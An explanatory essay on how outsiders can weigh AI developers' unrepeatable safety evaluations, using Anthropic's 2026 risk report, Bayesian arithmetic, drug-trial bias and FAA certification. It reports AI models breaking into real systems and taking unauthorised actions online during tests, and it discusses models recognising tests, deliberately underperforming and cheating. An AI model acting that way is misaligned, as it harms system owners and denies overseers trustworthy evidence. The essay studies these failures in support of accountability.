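# Judging AI Developers' Private Safety Evaluations That Outsiders Cannot Repeat

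## What a private safety evaluation is and why outsiders cannot repeat it

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence test their own models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour, then publish their conclusions. Such a test or analysis is a safety evaluation. It is private when the party that profits from the system does it using models, test questions or records that outsiders cannot get. Aircraft manufacturers and nuclear reactor vendors also test their own products, under rules their regulators have developed over decades.

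In a recent case, the *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, AI acting on aims its makers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low" in February. The company raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The new rating applies to the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. One of them, called Model 2, is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the company's released flagship. Staff use Model 2 heavily for coding and for generating data, and the company has no plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders who doubt the rating can read the report's 186 pages of argument, but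 they cannot query Model 2 themselves.

The rating is an alignment claim, meaning a claim that an AI system does not, and will not, pursue aims its developer did not intend. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes the definition of misalignment that Anthropic used. A computation inside a model is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would call it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave). Under this definition misalignment "need not be observable". Unlike a test score, which records what a model did on a set of questions, an alignment claim also covers what the model would do in situations that nobody has tried. A developer therefore has to infer the claim from many tests together, and a sceptic would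 have to redo many of them.

### Who relies on these statements

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists users, policymakers, investors and insurers among the people who need to verify that promised safeguards exist. Regulators decide whether to intervene, and legislators decide whether existing law is enough. Business customers decide whether to let a model into their code, their records or their dealings with the public. Insurers decide whether to cover losses caused by AI or exclude them, and some have asked governments to settle the matter of exclusions. Investors have a newer reason to read safety documents closely because Anthropic has filed an S-1, the registration statement that comes before a sale of shares to the American public (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Citizens decide whether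 to use the products and what to ask of their governments.

A one-word rating is more useful for some of these decisions than for others. Anthropic's "low" rating concerns catastrophic harm, so even if it is sound, a bank learns little from it about how often a coding agent will damage its systems in smaller ways.

### System cards and risk reports

Most of these conclusions appear in two kinds of document. One is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes a single underlying model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block work in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The card covers benchmark scores, safeguards, alignment risk and the model's possible welfare.

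Cards can change after publication. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk in the card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body. The same corrections covered a test called BenchCAD, for which Anthropic had described a grading change it had not yet made when it ran the test for the published scores. Anyone who had followed the published method would have graded the answers differently from Anthropic and had no way to find out why the results disagreed.

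A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose. Anthropic issues one every three to six months. It covers the company's models together, including those only its staff use, and may be the only detailed public account of a system like Model 2. The August report supports its case on misalignment with eight main claims, then lists limitations. One is that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, may be more common than Anthropic believes. The public version is shorter than the private one because some material was redacted. Anthropic produces these reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework. The version of the policy in force since July 2026 has sections on redaction and external review.

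### Trusting, reviewing and repeating

An outsider can take a private evaluation on trust, review it or repeat it.

Taking a private safety evaluation on trust means accepting its conclusion because of who reached it. Anthropic does not ask for this. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". A disclosure in the August risk report shows why, even when nobody means to mislead. Anthropic runs classifiers, automatic filters that should stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these filters were off for one group of users from May 2025 to April 2026. Lü Qian (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article for the Chinese business outlet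 Yicai, explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging for about 50,000 outside contractors, so routine monitoring missed the gap for almost a year. Anthropic found no evidence of misuse, but it had published its February risk report during those eleven months, so readers who trusted that report shared the company's mistaken belief about its own safeguards.

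A reviewer of an evaluation examines someone else's evidence and reasoning without running the test again. How much a review can establish depends on what the reviewer sees. Mowshowitz worked from the public version of the August report and found several of its claims hard to evaluate as an outsider, particularly those that rest on Anthropic's experience of its own training processes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. They read nothing else, and in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* they describe their review as relatively lightweight. For the part of the report about AI speeding up AI research, Anthropic gave METR the private version and extensive other non-public data, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section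 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

Repeating an evaluation means independently running the same test on the same system and comparing the results. This requires the model in the configuration the developer tested, the same questions, the same grading, permission, and enough computing power. A similar test on a similar model can be valuable, but if its result differs from the developer's, nobody can tell whether the developer made a mistake or the two systems were different.

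### What stands in the way of repetition

The most obvious reason outsiders cannot repeat some evaluations is that the company never releases the model. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Outsiders can test the models Anthropic sells and draw inferences about Model 2, but these are less reliable because Model 2 is more capable. Mistaken inferences also matter more for Model 2, since staff already rely on it for the company's own engineering.

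Even when a model has been released, the developer may have tested a different version from the one customers receive. Developers usually switch off a model's safeguards before testing its skill at hacking, to measure the model rather than its filters. A customer who ran the same tasks on the public version would mostly learn how well the filters work. An outsider can avoid this problem with the developer's help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and with deliberate access to the internet, which hardly anyone else could have done. It reported in August 2026 that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes the episode.

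Test questions are often secret. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon contains hazardous questions and, worse, the correct answers to them. Cyber tests may include working attacks. Other tests draw on a company's internal work. CoBench, described by Lü, consists of 449 real problems from Anthropic's own research and development. Model 2 scored 62.8% on it, and Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff entirely would score at least 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, below the 54.8% of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Outsiders cannot tell whether that drop was noise, an effect of training, or a flaw in the test.

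Secrecy can also hide faults in a test from the company that commissioned it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cyber tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection live. Anthropic was wrong about the test conditions for months, and anyone who had seen only the scores and the test description would have been wrong too.

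Current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but developers commonly keep the full text from customers, which can make scores harder to interpret. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to examine the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. Someone with only the final answers would have the same score but much less evidence of whether the model had cheated or deliberately underperformed. METR also drew confidence from OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions, so part of this outside evaluation still depended on the developer's own statements.

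Evaluations also become harder to repeat over time because developers continually adjust models and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. As a small example, Anthropic changed some of the safeguards after publishing the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card, and had to add that certain welfare concerns in it applied to the earlier version of the safeguards. Pre-release versions are even harder to recover. One of the four break-ins, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so testing the version that customers received would not repeat what happened.

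Terms of use can deter researchers who have everything else they need to repeat an evaluation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a study of seven leading developers. None offered comprehensive protection for outside safety research, and leading companies' terms prohibited some of it, including attempts to break through a model's safeguards to assess threats to national security. Researchers who went ahead risked account suspension or legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. The brief also found that companies did not release evaluations in a form others could reproduce, so even a researcher with full permission would have had to guess at the method. These findings date from February 2025, and companies may have changed their terms since.

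The last obstacle to repeating an evaluation is cost. Anthropic first looked for break-ins in roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. In August 2026, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff came across a set of relevant records that the search had missed, so the company widened it to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as serious as the four already known. Even if Anthropic handed over the transcripts, an outside group would need a model good enough to read them, and few universities or charities could pay to run one millions of times.

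### Reasons for secrecy, and the developer's interest

Much of this secrecy has a sound purpose. In an April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it removed text that would raise the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public ...". The first ground is easy to accept for weapons-related test questions or a description of the gaps in a company's monitoring. The second can be interpreted more broadly, though publishing training methods would give them to competitors. Published test questions also tend to end up in the data developers use to train new models, and high scores then show little more than memorization. Developers also have reason to withhold transcripts of real use, because they contain other people's private information.

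The company making these judgements also gains from a reassuring answer. It earns money by selling access to its models, so a rating high enough to justify withdrawing one would be expensive, especially for a company about to sell shares. But the incentive does not always favour the lowest possible rating. Lü reads the August report partly as a message to investors, in which talk of danger and of a stronger unreleased model shows that Anthropic is still ahead. Mowshowitz credits the company with disclosing alarming facts that it had no duty to disclose, assuming it has not left out the worst of them. Readers of the public version cannot test that assumption. Brundage and colleagues say more generally that public information rarely allows anyone to tell whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

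As a partial answer, Anthropic says it shows the redacted text to an internal stress-testing team and some external reviewers, and asks them whether the redactions were appropriate. Brundage and colleagues would go further. They observe that companies in many industries already show sensitive records to financial auditors, prospective buyers and security testers under strict contracts. If they are right, confidentiality is a reason not to publish everything, but a much weaker reason to keep qualified outsiders from running the tests themselves.

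## Working out how much an unrepeated result is worth

A developer's favourable test result is evidence of safety only if an unsafe system would have been less likely to get the same result. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the system is safe divided by its probability if the system is unsafe. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely either way, so it is not evidence about safety. The higher the ratio is above 1, the stronger the evidence that the system is safe.

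To use the ratio, an outsider converts their initial confidence from a percentage to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back to a percentage. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence.

### One honest test

An outsider might think, before seeing any test, that a system has an 80% chance of being safe, or odds of 4 to 1. The developer runs one test, once, and would publish the result whichever way it came out. Safe systems pass this test 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20%, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 95 divided by 20, or 4.75. Multiplying 4 by 4.75 gives odds of 19 to 1, so after a pass the system has a 95% chance of being safe. Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 such systems, 76 of the 80 safe ones and 4 of the 20 unsafe ones would pass, so 76 of the 80 that pass would be safe.

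These figures are invented, and the example treats every system as either safe or unsafe, although a real one may be safe for some uses and dangerous for others. It also assumes that the outsider knows both pass rates, which for a real test somebody has to estimate, ideally by trying it on systems already known to be safe or unsafe. The pass rate of unsafe systems matters more than that of safe ones. If unsafe systems passed half the time, a pass would raise confidence only to 88%. A test that passed just 80% of safe systems, but still only 20% of unsafe ones, would raise it to 94%. A developer that publishes a pass without estimating how often an unsafe system would also pass has therefore left out the most important number.

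Outsiders can agree on how strong the test's evidence is even if they start from different probabilities. Someone who started at 50% would multiply their odds by the same 4.75 and end at 83%.

### When the developer chooses which result to publish

Now suppose the developer ran five versions of the test, with different wording or grading, and published only a passing result. If the five results are independent, an unsafe system fails all of them about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so it passes at least one 67% of the time. A safe system is almost certain to pass at least one. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and confidence that the system is safe is only about 86%. An outsider who doesn't know about the other versions will still be 95% confident, and so will expect one such pass in twenty to come from an unsafe system, when the true figure is about one in seven.

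The full set of results would have been much more informative. Five passes out of five would raise confidence above 99.9%, while one pass out of five would cut it to well below 1%.

A team can select results this way in good faith. If it suspects a grading bug whenever a system fails, and reruns the test only then, it gives an unsafe system extra chances to pass.

A well-documented case of selective publication comes from tests of quality rather than safety. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million of these contests and found an undisclosed policy that let a few companies test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers worked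 for Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the site, and they disclosed this. In the worked example, an unsafe system with 27 chances would pass at least once 99.8% of the time, so a published pass would leave confidence at 80%, where it began.

Safety reports can have the same problem. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns that developers may emphasise the defences they tested and leave out attacks they never ran or results they find difficult to disclose. Academic researchers have the opposite incentive, because a successful attack is easier to publish than a failed one, so their papers may make models look less safe than they are.

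### What a repetition adds

An independent repetition can more than offset the effect of selective reporting. If an outside group runs the test once and would report either result, a second passing result multiplies the odds by another 4.75 and raises confidence from 86% to about 97%.

That gain depends on the two tests failing for different reasons. Suppose both share a flaw, such as a missing category of dangerous request, or a model that recognises both as tests and behaves well for them. An unsafe system that passed the first test because of the flaw will also pass the second. The second pass then has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so confidence stays at about 86%. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a paper on the economics of information, calls a result that is equally likely in every case "neutral" news. A partly shared flaw gives a smaller gain. For example, if unsafe systems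 that passed the first test pass the second 60% of the time, confidence reaches about 90%.

| What the outsider has seen | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| No test | none | 80% |
| One honest pass | 4.75 | 95% |
| A pass selected from five attempts | 1.5 | 86% |
| The selected pass and an independent repetition | 1.5 × 4.75 | 97% |
| The selected pass and a repetition with a partly shared flaw | 1.5 × 1.6 | 90% |
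| The selected pass and a repetition with a fully shared flaw | 1.5 × 1 | 86% |

Repeating a test exactly is a good way to expose selective reporting, mistakes in running the test and invented results, but a poor way to expose faults in its design. Anyone who had rerun Anthropic's misconfigured cyber tests with the same set-up would have had the same live internet connection. A differently designed test can catch such faults, but a disagreement between the two results is harder to interpret.

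Exact repetitions seem to be rare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the field, and one person assessed all ten papers.

### What "no failures in 300 runs" means

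Many safety results are counts. A developer might report that its model took a forbidden action in none of 300 runs. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. With a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. Any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%.

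The shortcut is to divide three by the number of runs. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They took the rule from *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*, a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, and said it applied to samples of more than 30.

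A 1% ceiling on the failure rate is high for a system in heavy use. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs has a 97% chance of completing a 300-run test without a failure, but it would fail about 100 times in a million uses. A developer would need about three million runs without a failure to lower the ceiling to one in a million.

The ceiling is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet happened, argues that using the 95% ceiling to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. For example, a regulator that entered 1% as the failure rate of a system with 300 clean runs would rank it as less safe than a system that had failed 50 times in 10,000 runs, although the first may well be safer. The paper recommends combining the data with whatever else is known about the system and considering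 the whole range of plausible rates.

The rule holds only if the runs resemble the situations in which people will use the system, the runs are independent, and the developer would notice a failure. Three hundred runs of short English conversations put no ceiling on the failure rate in week-long coding jobs or in Korean. Running the same 300 prompts ten times does not amount to 3,000 independent runs, because an easy prompt will be easy each time. If the grading software misses half of the failures, the real ceiling is about 2%.

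### What outsiders can infer from silence

In the five-version example, the outsider could not see the failures. Economists have argued that outsiders can often infer such failures, because a company with good news would have published it.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows how many. The seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number, even with no competitors and a nearly empty box.

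Milgrom reached the same conclusion for any interested party trying to persuade a decision-maker, including a regulated firm facing its regulator. In a second version of the model, the decision-maker has time for only some of the evidence, much as someone with an afternoon to read a system card does. The firm presents its most favourable items, and the decision-maker should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item presented.

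In the worked example, an outsider who knows that the developer ran the test once but sees no result should infer a failure and lower their confidence from 80% to 20%.

The inference depends on the outsider knowing that the evidence exists. Milgrom's first model in effect lets the buyer check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which outsiders can rarely do with an AI developer. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explores why managers withhold information even when it is not a trade secret. If some companies have no evidence, a company with bad evidence can stay silent and pass for one of them. If the outsider thinks there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, silence lowers the outsider's confidence to 70%, a mild penalty for hiding a failure.

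Silence is also ambiguous when the company has another good reason for secrecy. In a 1983 model by the accounting scholar Verrecchia, described in lecture slides by Zhu, investors cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding bad news or keeping good news from competitors who could use it. AI developers can give the same reason for secrecy, and can also cite the danger of publishing instructions for misuse. If the outsider knows that the developer ran the test but expects it to keep half its passes secret for such reasons, silence lowers confidence only to 70%, as in the previous case.

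*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists several further assumptions behind the argument and cases in which they fail. Customers may not notice that a result is missing, and restaurants have usually not displayed poor hygiene reports until regulators forced them to. Cigarette makers all had a reason to keep quiet about long-term harm, because even the maker of a less harmful brand could lose sales if the public came to fear smoking. AI developers could be similarly tempted to keep quiet about a danger common to all advanced models.

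Compulsory disclosure can also discourage testing. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a company that must publish everything it learns chooses to learn less. A drug manufacturer, for example, might limit its studies of side effects. A law that requires AI developers to publish all their safety tests would therefore work better if it also required them to run certain tests.

A developer can help readers interpret what it leaves out without publishing anything hazardous. It can list every test it ran, including those whose results it withholds, and let a trusted outsider check its reasons for withholding them.

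### Evidence from drug trials

Medical researchers have measured how results differ when a product's maker pays for the study. Most clinical trial reports name their funders, so researchers can compare manufacturer-funded trials with the rest. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

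Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.17 to 1.37. If half of the other studies were favourable, about 64% of the sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51), but only 0.83 times as likely to draw conclusions that agreed with their own results (0.70 to 0.98). The findings on harms were largely inconclusive, because only four papers had data and the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

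The standard checks for bias did not explain the difference. The review found no gap between sponsored and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping people in a trial from knowing who is getting which treatment. This is discouraging for outsiders who can review a private safety evaluation but cannot repeat it, because an evaluation can follow good methods on paper and still favour the company that paid for it.

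Industry-funded trials may favour the funder's product because companies pay for trials of products they have good reason to think will work. This explanation fits less well when a trial compares two drugs directly. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined such trials of statins, which lower cholesterol. Among industry-funded trials, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times higher when its own maker had paid, after allowing for other factors. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is clear. A company can get such results without falsifying anything, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak dose of the competitor's.

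More recently, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found the same pattern, with 92% of trials funded only by industry favouring the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding.

These figures give outsiders a reason to assume that unsafe systems pass more often when the developer runs the test itself. They cannot be used directly in the likelihood ratio for an AI test, because they combine deserved and undeserved favourable results, and only undeserved passes make a pass less informative.

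### Reporting details that make a result worth more

Some of the uncertainty comes from how developers report their tests, and developers could remove it without giving anyone access to a model. According to Brundage and colleagues, system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods, and some analyses have found that the quality of reporting is declining.

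A pass is stronger evidence when the developer set the pass mark before running the test. If a model gives dangerous help in 22% of attempts, it fails against a limit of 15% and passes against a limit of 25%. A developer free to pick the limit afterwards can pass almost any model, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. Anthropic's 85% mark on its internal CoBench test is useful to outsiders as long as the company keeps to it when a model comes close. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends registering the plan for each test before running it, so others can see whether the developer changed the plan.

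When a developer reports every run, including failed and abandoned ones, outsiders can judge the whole record instead of a passing result the developer selected. Singh and colleagues asked Chatbot Arena to permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company may test at once. A safety report could similarly state how many versions of each test the developer tried and why it discarded any of them.

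The report should also identify exactly what the developer tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that nobody can replicate a study that omits the model's name and version, the prompts or the settings. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on Chatbot Arena's public ranking was the one its developer offered to customers. A date is not enough to identify a model, since developers update models without renaming them. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore asks for the exact version identifier, the settings used to generate answers, a description of any surrounding safeguards testers can observe, and a note of whether anyone got the same result after the next update.

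## How aviation regulators accept a manufacturer's own tests

American aircraft manufacturers test their own aircraft, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on the results when it decides whether to approve a design by issuing a type certificate. The procedure manufacturers must follow covers three things that AI developers decide for themselves whether to do: set a pass mark in advance, identify the exact version tested and account for every test.

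*Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, Part 21 of the eCFR (the US government's online edition of federal regulations), requires manufacturers to test the reliability of new airliners in flight. An airliner with a new type of jet engine must fly for at least 300 hours, to give reasonable assurance that the aircraft and its equipment work properly. The minimum is 150 hours if a certificated aircraft already uses that type of engine.

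### Agreeing what the company must show, and how

Certification starts with a list of the rules the design must meet, called the certification basis. By default these are the airworthiness rules in force on the day the company applies, so the company cannot choose its standard after seeing its results. If the design has a novel feature that the rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. An application for an airliner normally lasts five years, and a company that takes longer has to accept more recent rules.

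The company then proposes how it will show compliance with each rule. The FAA's advisory circular *Applicant's Showing of Compliance and Certifying Statement of Compliance* (2011) describes a "compliance listing" for this. The listing identifies the design by its drawings and their revision level. For each rule, it gives the method, such as a flight test, a ground test, an analysis or similarity to an approved design, and refers to the supporting data. The company submits a first version early and updates it as work proceeds. The first and final versions stay permanently in the project file. If the company dropped a test without saying so, the listing would have a gap beside the rule that the test was meant to address.

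The eCFR's *Proof of compliance* also limits how a manufacturer can show that an airliner flies safely. The manufacturer must test an aircraft of that type or use calculations that are based on test results and just as accurate. It must cover each appropriate combination of weight and balance, so it cannot test only the loads at which the aircraft handles best.

The company uses a flight test to show that its aircraft meets the reliability requirement. It writes a test plan, and the FAA or its delegate approves the plan before the flights that will count toward compliance.

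### Checking the aircraft before the test

A test proves little about a design if the aircraft tested doesn't match it. The company must therefore carry out conformity checks, inspecting the materials, parts and assembly to confirm that they match the documented design. It signs a statement of conformity for each aircraft or part that it presents to the FAA for testing. Under section 21.33, nobody may change the aircraft between the conformity check and the FAA's test without the FAA's permission.

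The FAA uses the same idea to apply the test results to the aircraft that passengers board. Each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Part 21 classes a later design change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. For a major change, the manufacturer must show compliance again for whatever the change affects. AI developers have no equivalent duty when they update a model under the same name.

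### Running the test

Before the official flight tests, the company must show that the aircraft meets the structural rules and has completed its ground tests. Under section 21.35, it must also send the FAA a report of its own test flights, signed by its test pilot. The company then makes whatever further flight tests the FAA finds necessary, using a pilot it provides, so the regulator decides when there is enough evidence. If the pilot is unwilling to make a required flight, or if the aircraft breaks a rule in a way that makes further flying pointless or too dangerous, the company must stop the tests until it corrects the problem.

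FAA staff or delegates may watch a company's test, which is then called a witnessed test. They can see whether the crew follows the plan and whether anyone leaves out a bad run, though they still depend on the company's equipment. The FAA can also check the company's result with a test of its own, called a confirmatory test. Section 21.33 requires the applicant to allow any inspection and any flight or ground test needed to determine compliance. Under another section, the company must report how it calibrated its measuring instruments, and the FAA may make its own flights to check the report. This check is sensible because a badly calibrated airspeed sensor could distort many results at once.

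Syfert's *Inspections and tests* reproduces section 21.140, which requires a company that holds or wants a production certificate to let the FAA witness any necessary tests, including those at a supplier. The regulations don't require the FAA to repeat every test, but a company that knows the FAA might repeat one has a reason to report accurately.

When feasible, the company flies the 300 hours on the same aircraft it used for its other compliance flights. 300 hours is short by airline safety standards. If a particular failure never occurs in that time, the test can rule out only rates above about one per 100 hours, and the same limit, counted per run, applies to 300 clean runs of an AI model.

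The reliability test is so short that it reveals little about how often engines shut down. Part 21 limits how often engines may shut down in flight on twin-engine aircraft that airlines fly far from any airport. For aircraft approved to fly up to three hours from an airport, the limit is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours across the world fleet, or one per 50,000 engine-hours. A twin-engine aircraft accumulates only 600 engine-hours during the test. If its engines shut down exactly as often as the limit allows, it has a 99% chance of finishing without a shutdown. If they shut down ten times as often, it still has an 89% chance. A test without a shutdown is therefore weak evidence for telling these two engines apart, with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1.

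Bringing the 95% upper bound on the shutdown rate down to the limit would take about 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. The FAA gets evidence on that scale from aircraft in service. Under one route to approval for long flights away from airports, the manufacturer must track and report problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of the world fleet. For twin-engine aircraft, it must continue until the shutdown rate is stable and within the limit. Manufacturers must also report an engine failure, and many other serious faults, within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. The 300-hour test is better suited to catching frequent faults, and the FAA does not certify an airliner on that test alone.

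### Signing for the result

Under section 21.20, the applicant must show compliance, tell the FAA how it did so, and certify that it has met every requirement. The FAA's circular provides the wording for this statement, which begins "I certify that we have complied with all applicable requirements". Someone with authority over the project signs it after all the compliance work is complete. That person cannot be one of the FAA's delegates, because delegates act for the government and showing compliance is the applicant's job.

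The FAA must then find for itself that the design meets the rules, or that other features make up for any rule it does not meet. It must also find that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category. This second finding lets the FAA refuse a design that satisfies every written rule but has a danger the rules did not foresee.

A manufacturer that makes false statements to the FAA can lose its certificate. Until November 2025, section 21.2 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* (2021) banned fraudulent, intentionally false or misleading statements in applications and in records used to show compliance. The FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) replaced that section with a common set of rules in Part 3. The new section 3.403 bans fraudulent and intentionally false statements, as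 well as knowing omissions of material facts. Violations can lead to a civil penalty or the loss of a certificate. The new section no longer uses the word "misleading", although the ban on omissions may cover much of the same conduct.

The FAA had also proposed to ban unintentional material errors. Industry groups objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems. The final rule does not ban such errors, but section 3.405 lets the FAA suspend or withdraw an approval if an unintentional error was material to it.

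The ban on knowing omissions gives the FAA some of the assurance that readers of a system card lack. The FAA cannot always check whether a company has reported everything it knows, but it can punish a company it catches hiding something. The ban does not cover dangers the company never investigated.

A 2020 law added a requirement that airliner manufacturers submit safety-critical information to the FAA and keep disclosing it as the design develops. The FAA proposed detailed rules in *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) and reissued its interim policy in March 2026 as *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*.

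### How the FAA delegates its own work

Manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking that the FAA could do itself. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, federal law allows the agency to delegate the examination, testing and inspection behind a certificate to qualified private people. In the 1940s, the FAA's predecessor began appointing individual designees, including engineers, manufacturing inspectors and pilot examiners, to help with its workload. In the 1950s, the government began to authorise whole organisations, starting with makers of small aircraft, engines and propellers.

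The current scheme for companies is Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under Part 183 of the regulations. The FAA authorises a company, and a unit of the company's staff then makes certain findings on the government's behalf. The FAA's *General ACODA Briefing* lists eight types of ODA, including separate ones for type certificates, production certificates and repairs. The FAA's latest procedures, dated October 2025, will eventually reduce the number of individual designees in favour of ODAs, according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from an aviation trade association.

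A company with an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) must still show compliance before its ODA unit reviews the data, and someone outside the unit must sign the final statement. But the people who show compliance and the people who check it may all work for the manufacturer, so a test can count as witnessed when only the manufacturer's employees are present.

This arrangement depends on unit members being free to tell their managers that a test has failed. The FAA's *ODA Webinar Presentation* describes an FAA team that supports investigations into alleged interference by ODA holders, and a process for setting the minimum surveillance of each holder according to risk.

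For each project, the company submits a certification plan, and FAA staff decide which findings to make themselves and which to delegate. Congress limited their discretion in 2020. Except for routine tasks, the FAA may not delegate a finding about an airliner's critical features, including novel ones, until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about how people will behave.

The FAA can also take back work it has delegated. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*. In 2025 it returned part of that work, with FAA inspectors and Boeing's unit issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. That year it also renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. Alternating weeks lets the FAA compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's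 unit. If the inspectors kept finding more defects, the FAA would have reason to doubt the unit's work.

### The case for delegation

Defenders of delegation argue first that the engineers who know a new design best usually work for the company that created it, and that a government office would struggle to recruit the same range of specialists for every project. JDA Solutions' *FAA's lethargic Aircraft Certification must have IMMEDIATE HELP*, a blog post from an aviation consultancy, calls ODA holders a significant source of engineering and airworthiness knowledge. It argues that the 737 MAX case exposed failures in Boeing's ODA unit, and that nobody found the same failures at other companies.

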